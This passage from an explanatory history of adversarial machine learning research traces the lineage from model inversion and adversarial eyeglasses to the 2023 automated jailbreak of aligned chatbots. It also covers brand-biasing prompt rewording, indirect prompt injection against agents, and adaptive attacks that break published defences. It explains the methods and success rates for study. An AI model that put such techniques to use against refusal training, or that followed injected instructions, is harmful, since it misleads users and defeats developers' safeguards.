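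Regulators must consider every means that the owner or anybody else is reasonably likely to use, so evidence about real attackers also matters to the legal question. A developer could argue that nobody is likely to spend weeks inverting a model to get a blurred face. The opinion sets no number for "insignificant", but it lets developers support a claim of anonymity with evidence that the model resists state-of-the-art attacks. In April 2025, a presentation by the EDPB (2025) secretariat listed the kinds of attack to test, including model inversion, reconstruction, and attribute and membership inference.

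Even if a company collected its training data illegally, the EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to later use of the model, provided the company has made it anonymous and using it involves no personal data. That gives companies a reason to report results from weak attacks. The work on face reconstruction found that a defence can look effective because the test used an old attack at its published settings.

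NIST's guide, whose current edition dates from March 2025, is voluntary. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge and by the stage at which the attack happens, much as the Carnegie Mellon papers describe their attackers. Its index lists evasion, reconstruction and membership inference as separate classes but has no separate entry for model inversion.

The NIST guide calls the eyeglass frames one of the first attacks possible in the physical world. Its introduction cites the 2016 study, among others, when describing people in glasses whom systems misidentified "in high-security settings", but in that study the researchers wore the glasses themselves and tested them on their own networks. NIST is more careful about defences. It names three kinds that have held up so far: training on altered inputs, averaging a model's answers over random noise, and mathematically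 proving that small changes cannot alter an answer. All three reduce accuracy or add computing time, and NIST still considers building a model that resists evasion without losing accuracy an open problem.

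## The papers on attacking aligned language models compared with the earlier work

By 2023 many people used machine learning through chatbots, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a program can find text that makes a chatbot comply when added to a harmful request. One of the six authors was Matt Fredrikson, who had led the work on model inversion. Andy Zou and Zico Kolter were also at Carnegie Mellon, Zifan Wang was at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr were at Google DeepMind.

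### A search for text that defeats a refusal

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training a model to refuse a request makes a refusal very probable. Suppose the laboratory with the face-recognition lock also has a chatbot whose developer has trained it not to explain how to disable the alarm. If Ben asks how, the probability that it starts to explain might be 0.001. The attack searches for text that raises this probability when added to his request.

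The attack minimizes an error equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the desired reply. This error is 6.9 when the probability is 0.001 and 0.1 when it is 0.9. The eyeglass study used almost the same error, with a person's name in place of a reply.

People had already written "jailbreaks" by hand, wording requests to get around a chatbot's rules. Carlini, Nasr and others had reported shortly before, in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), that automatic methods mostly failed on aligned models. To test the new method, Zou's team wrote some examples of harmful requests and had an uncensored language model produce 500 in the same style.

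The team first attacked two open models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each model, the program used 25 requests to find a single text, which then worked on 98 of 100 new requests to Vicuna and 84 of 100 to Llama 2, Meta's chat model. AutoPrompt, an earlier search method, worked on 98 and 35. On this test, the new method therefore did better only against Llama 2, which was harder to attack.

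The team then tried texts found on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model, against commercial services whose internals they could not see. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on 388 new requests.

| Service | Request alone | One text found on the open models | Any of four texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
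| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and its introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two.) The last column counts a request as a success if any of the four texts worked. For PaLM 2 the team also drew eight answers per attempt, so the attacker could get up to 32 answers to one request. Counting this way would overstate an attacker's success against a lock that allows three attempts, but a chatbot user can usually ask again.

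Claude 2 answered only about eight of the 388 requests, but the researchers doubted that this meant it was much safer. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and attacks tend to carry over well between a model and its imitations, which would favour the attack on GPT-3.5. Claude's chat interface also seemed to have a separate filter that blocked some requests before the model saw them. The attack worked on Claude 2 in a few more cases when the researchers changed the conversation by hand, but they did not measure how often.

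### Three threat models side by side

| | Model inversion, 2015 | Eyeglass frames, 2016 | Language models, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A customer of a service that hosts models | A person in front of a camera | The chatbot's own user |
| Goal | Learn a face or an intimate survey answer | Get a wrong name, or one chosen person's name | Get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse |
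| Knowledge | White-box, or black-box with confidence scores | White-box; for Face++, only the top three names and their scores | White-box for the open models; only the answers of the commercial services |
| What the attacker may change | Any part of the input | Only the colours of a pair of glasses | Any text added to the request, but not the developer's own instructions |
| Test of success | A person can pick the victim out of a set of faces, or the guessed answer is right | The program gives the intended name, and nobody nearby notices an attack | The model makes a reasonable attempt to comply |
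| Who is harmed | People in the training data | The system's owner, or the person impersonated | Anyone whom the answer helps somebody to hurt |

Fredrikson et al. and Sharif et al. each described their attacker under the heading "Threat model" and listed dangers they left out. The 2023 paper has no such heading or list. It introduces its "adversarial setting" with an example of a user's request and the developer's instructions around it, and marks which part the user controls. Readers have to gather the rest of the last column from the experiments.

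### What carried over

In all three papers, the attacker searches for an input that makes a chosen output as probable as possible. In the 2015 paper, the attacker wants the input itself, because a picture that scores highly for a person may look like that person. The attackers in the eyeglass and chatbot papers want the output and use the input only to get it.

Both teams also began with models whose internals they could inspect and then attacked commercial systems, with Sharif's team turning to Face++ and Zou's team to chatbots. But Sharif's team ran a new search on Face++, guided by the scores it returned, while Zou's team reused the texts it had found on open models. That reuse depends on adversarial examples made for one model also working on others, which Sharif's team had mentioned in 2016 as a reason to think that other kinds of network were at risk.

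Both teams also looked for one solution that would work in many situations. The eyeglass program optimised a single pattern for 30 to 50 photographs at once, and the 2023 program optimised a single text for 25 requests and up to four models. When the 2023 search ran too long, the text became less effective on other models, which Zou and colleagues interpreted as overfitting to the models used in the search.

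All three papers express doubt about untested defences. Fredrikson's team warned in 2015 that an attacker might adapt to rounded scores. A year later, Sharif and colleagues wrote that earlier defences had either failed or been tested only on simple tasks and outdated networks. They proposed a different kind of defence, a program that would classify images by their attributes instead of pixel brightness, but left it to future work.

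By 2023 researchers had seen many more defences fail. Zou's team noted that detectors for altered images had "universally failed", because an attacker could fool the detector and the classifier together. They wrote that even the best defences for image classifiers were almost never used, because these defences were slow, reduced accuracy and stopped only narrowly defined attacks. Members of the team had helped develop two of the three defences they gave as examples. Kolter had worked on a 2019 method that averages a model's answers over random noise, and Wang and Fredrikson had worked on another defence in 2021 with Klas Leino, who had studied memorisation with Fredrikson.

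The 2015 abstract said that developers could prevent the attacks with almost no loss of usefulness. The 2023 paper offers no defence. It leaves open whether developers could train a model on requests containing the attack, paired with the right refusals, and whether the model would stay useful afterwards.

Before publishing, the 2023 team shared its results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Security researchers commonly warn a system's owner this way. The eyeglass paper doesn't mention warning Face++, so the 2023 team may not have learned this practice from the earlier Carnegie Mellon work.

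### What changed when the user became the attacker

Ben is an outsider when he wears Ana's glasses to deceive someone else's lock, but when he types a forbidden question into a chatbot, he is its customer and wants the answer it gives. Nobody is beside him to notice anything odd, so the attack doesn't have to be inconspicuous. He is more like Gilmer and colleagues' thief with a stolen phone, who has to fool only the phone's lock, than like a shopper in patterned glasses.

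Text also makes the search harder. Gradient descent can change a picture in small steps, because a pixel can go from 0.50 to 0.51, but a token can only be swapped for another item from a fixed list. The gradient still gives a rough idea of which replacements might help, but a program has to try them to find out, and it cannot try every possible text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, typical of open models at the time, there are about 10^90 possible texts of 20 tokens.

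Zou and colleagues suggested that earlier researchers had missed such attacks partly because they were working on text classifiers, such as programs that decide whether a review is positive. Someone attacking a classifier must not change the text so much that the right answer changes, so researchers often allowed only synonyms. The dispute over Lp norms was about a similar problem with pictures, since altering a few pixels can turn one handwritten digit into another. Zou and colleagues considered their own threat model "substantially more clear-cut" because, in theory, the model should refuse a harmful request whatever text surrounds it.

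They are right about the input, but the output is harder to judge than in the earlier studies. A face-recognition program returns a name, which is either the intended one or not. A chatbot may agree to help and then give instructions that do not work. The team counted a reply as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt, and acknowledged that a person may have to decide this. Their percentages measure how often refusal training failed, not how often a user got something harmful that he could not have found elsewhere.

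The researchers thought publishing would do little direct harm for the time being, because handwritten jailbreaks were already common. They accepted that these were the main way people attacked chatbots, much as phishing gangs crop logos instead of computing gradients. But they worried that an automatic method would be faster, and that the stakes would rise once language models could take actions by themselves.

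The freedom to use any text may also make this attack easier to detect. Some of the texts the program found were partly readable, but much of the content was nonsense that hardly any ordinary user would type. The paper does not test a filter that looks for nonsense. An attacker could respond to such a filter by searching for text that reads naturally, which would be a requirement similar to the eyeglass study's.

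### Questions worded to favour a brand

*LLM Whisperer*, published the following year, had a similar requirement but a different kind of attacker. Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2024) studied companies and websites that suggest prompts, the questions or instructions a user sends to a chatbot. The co-authors included Bauer, Fredrikson, and Wang from the 2023 team.

Suppose Ana wants to buy a laptop, and a shopping site offers her a ready-made question for a chatbot. The site's owner has worded it to make the chatbot recommend one manufacturer more often, and he succeeds if it does so without either the question or the answer making Ana suspicious. He cannot change the model or its developer's instructions, but he can test different wordings beforehand. Ana is the victim here, whereas the user in the 2023 study was the attacker.

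The team altered questions by replacing a few words with synonyms. They wrote their own lists, because existing dictionaries offered substitutes that people would notice, such as "raw" for "newest". A single question could have as many as 6,144 versions. For each version, a program computed

−log P(next words ∈ T | question)

and kept the version with the lowest value. T is a set of words that stand for the brand, such as "Apple" and "MacBook". If the probability that the answer begins with one of them rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the value falls from 2.30 to 0.69. The 2023 formula had the same form but aimed at one particular reply, while this one accepts any word in the set.

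The attacker needs the model's next-token probabilities for this, but not its parameters. Commercial chatbots did not supply these probabilities, so Lin and colleagues used six small open models and collected 1,000 answers to each question. Among brands that a model had named in 0.1% to 50% of its answers, the altered questions raised the rate by an average of only 0.43 to 2.05 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest increase was 78.3 points.

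Changing one word in a question about petrol stations produced one of the larger effects. Shell appeared in 10.3% of the answers from Gemma, a small Google model, when the question was about the "ultimate" station and in 57.4% when it was about the "premier" one. On GPT-3.5, a commercial model, the same substitution raised the rate from 41.7% to 90.1%. The effects on GPT-3.5 correlated strongly with those on one open model (0.86), but the correlation was below 0.4 for most pairings of a commercial and an open model.

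Ordinary rewording can also have a large effect. The researchers asked ChatGPT for several versions of each question and compared how often each version led to a given brand. The gap between the highest and lowest rates averaged 3.6 to 18.6 points, depending on the model. In one case, Gemma always named the pressure-cooker brand Instant Pot at the start of its answers to one wording and never did for another. These gaps are between the best and worst wordings, so they are not directly comparable with the synonym results. But they suggest that a chatbot's recommendations already depend considerably on incidental differences in wording, which would make deliberate manipulation hard to prove.

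### How the team tested whether people notice

A program that rates similarity of meaning scored the altered questions as nearly identical to the originals. As a further check, the team recruited 845 people in the United States through Prolific, the website that the eyeglass team had used. They cited the 2018 user studies of Lp norms by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter among the evidence that a formula may not match what people notice.

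The study had twelve groups, one for each version, original or altered, of a question about each of six products. Each participant imagined shopping for the product and read one question, then one chatbot answer that appeared word by word. The study's title mentioned neither bias nor language models. Participants in the eyeglass study knew they were looking for an algorithm's work, so this test was closer to ordinary use, though nobody spent real money.

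Participants rated how clear the question was, whether it seemed biased, how satisfied they were with the answer, and so on, which gave eight comparisons per product. In 42 of the 48 comparisons, the two versions were equivalent within a margin set by the researchers. Of the other six, people preferred the altered version in three, two were inconclusive, and in one, people found the altered question about games consoles less clear. One of the paper's examples for this product replaced "diverse gaming options" with "dissimilar gaming options", which may explain the complaint. The researchers registered their plan before collecting data, but they say they added the equivalence test later.

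The table shows how many participants said they would pick the promoted brand and how many listed it among the brands recommended.

| Product | Would pick it, original question | Would pick it, altered question | Noticed it, original question | Noticed it, altered question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 25.0% | 57.1% | 33.8% | 80.0% |
| Internet provider | 23.9% | 39.1% | 46.2% | 78.2% |
| Parcel delivery | 10.6% | 41.4% | 22.7% | 58.6% |
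| Games console | 0% | 11.2% | 18.3% | 64.8% |
| Investment platform | 14.1% | 40.3% | 38.0% | 58.4% |
| Laptop | 5.3% | 7.1% | 61.3% | 74.3% |

Picks increased by about 20 points on average. The increase was statistically significant for every product except internet providers and laptops, and the increase in noticing was significant for all but laptops. This is direct evidence that a few synonyms can influence a choice without arousing suspicion, at least in an imagined purchase.

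It is also a best case for the attack, because the researchers chose questions with the largest measured effects. A real attacker can't always do that. A site paid by a laptop manufacturer has to promote laptops, for which the altered question made no significant difference. The impersonation trials with eyeglasses had a similar problem, since wearers who failed to impersonate one target could draw another.

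Lin's team estimated that the attack would be profitable even at low success rates. At late-2024 prices, showing an advertisement once cost 0.4 to 1 cent. Choosing a wording cost at most about 1.2 cents, which about three extra mentions of the brand would cover, and users would then pay for their own queries. The estimate covers one computation and leaves out the labour of writing synonym lists and persuading people to use the questions. The researchers suggested three defences but did not test them: warnings about prompts from strangers, regular audits of companies that supply prompts, and models less sensitive to wording.

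### Attacks on agents, and defences against attackers who adapt

The attacker may also write something that the model reads while working for an honest user. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as opening web pages or sending email. If Ana asks an agent to summarise her messages, and one from Ben contains an instruction to forward her files, the agent may follow it. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

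Chen Henry Wu, Rishi Shah and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, built 200 attack tasks on a set of working test websites. They got agents to pursue the attacker's goal in up to 67% of cases by making imperceptible changes to one image that covered less than 5% of a page's pixels. This attacker is closer to the person in eyeglasses than to the chatbot user of 2023, because he controls a small part of the system's input and people who look at it must not notice the attack. Neither Bauer nor Fredrikson was an author, so researchers at the same university could arrive at a similar threat model without them.

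*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Kolter, Fredrikson and others, 2025) reports on a public competition to make 22 agents break their rules. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000, or about 3.3%, succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 3.3% chance, at least one in 100 would succeed about 97% of the time. When the team tested a selection of the strongest attacks on 19 models, nearly all the models broke their rules for most of the forbidden actions within 10 to 100 queries. Larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

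These researchers also built defences. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Zou, Kolter, Fredrikson and others, describes a way to train a model so that its internal computations break down when it starts to produce something harmful. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested this method and 11 other defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). For most of the 12, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to each defence and had plenty of computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

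The same thing had happened to image classifiers. A defence that a determined expert can break 90% of the time may still stop people who copy an old attack from the internet. But the expert's success means that a developer cannot infer from tests with old attacks how well a defence will work against new ones.

### Two accounts of where the 2023 attack came from

The 2023 paper may have grown out of Carnegie Mellon's security work through Fredrikson, or it may have come mainly from two other lines of research, the mathematical study of robust image classifiers and the automatic search for prompts. The published record contains four kinds of evidence on this question, some stronger than others.

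Fredrikson co-wrote the 2014, 2015 and 2023 papers, but authorship does not show which ideas he contributed to the last one. Besides model inversion, he had worked on adversarial examples with Nicolas Papernot and on robust classifiers with Leino and Wang. None of the four eyeglass researchers is an author of the 2023 paper. Carlini is, and any security habits in the paper could have come from him. He had published his 2017 papers with David Wagner at a security conference and a security workshop, and Sharif's team had discussed his attack on speech recognition as related work in 2016.

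The 2023 paper cites Fredrikson's 2016 article with Papernot and his 2021 defence with Leino and Wang, but neither the model inversion papers nor the eyeglass papers. The eyeglass paper also draws on the 2016 article, but Zou and colleagues cite that article only among several general references on adversarial examples. The citation shows that they knew the article. The lack of citations to the model inversion and eyeglass papers is only weak evidence against their influence, since people seldom cite the work that shaped their habits.

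Counting citations can also suggest links that the papers' contents do not support. Lin and colleagues cite the 2016 eyeglass paper as a precedent for the set-up of their shopping study, although that paper has no shopping task and put off all tests with participants. Their citation of the 2018 norm studies is better evidence of a link, because those studies address the point for which they are cited.

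Sharif and colleagues' acknowledgement of Fredrikson shows that the two groups were in contact by 2016. But any influence it records went from Fredrikson to the eyeglass team, and it isn't evidence of influence on the language model work seven years later. The 2023 paper and the study of brand recommendations acknowledge the same Army Research Office grant, and CyLab also helped fund the second. Shared funding is an even looser connection, though, because a funder can support many projects that have little to do with each other.

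Zou's team call their method a simple extension of AutoPrompt and write that its main elements had all existed in very similar forms. They say that their adversarial setting mirrors earlier work on prompt tuning and on jailbreaks, including the 2023 study by Carlini and Nasr. This is strong evidence about the method, because researchers have little reason to understate their own originality. The technical details are consistent with this, since they describe one seemingly minor design choice that separates the new search from AutoPrompt.

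The second account therefore explains the 2023 attack better. The attack's method came from prompt search, and its assumptions about the attacker came from work on jailbreaks. The doubts about defences rest on their long record of failure with image classifiers, an area in which Kolter, Carlini and Fredrikson had all worked. Stating a threat model does not show Carnegie Mellon's influence in particular, since Gilmer and colleagues had urged the whole field in 2018 to define its attackers more carefully.

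Both accounts are partly right about the study of brand recommendations. Weiran Lin had already written two papers on attacking image classifiers with Bauer, Reiter, Sharif and Keane Lucas. Like the 2016 eyeglass paper, the study requires that people not notice the attack, and it tests this on people, as the eyeglass team did in its later work. Its error formula adapts the one from the 2023 paper and keeps the notation. The study thus combines the eyeglass group's standards with the newer attack on language models, and Bauer and Fredrikson are both among its authors. Only drafts or interviews could show what Fredrikson contributed to the 2023 paper in conversation.
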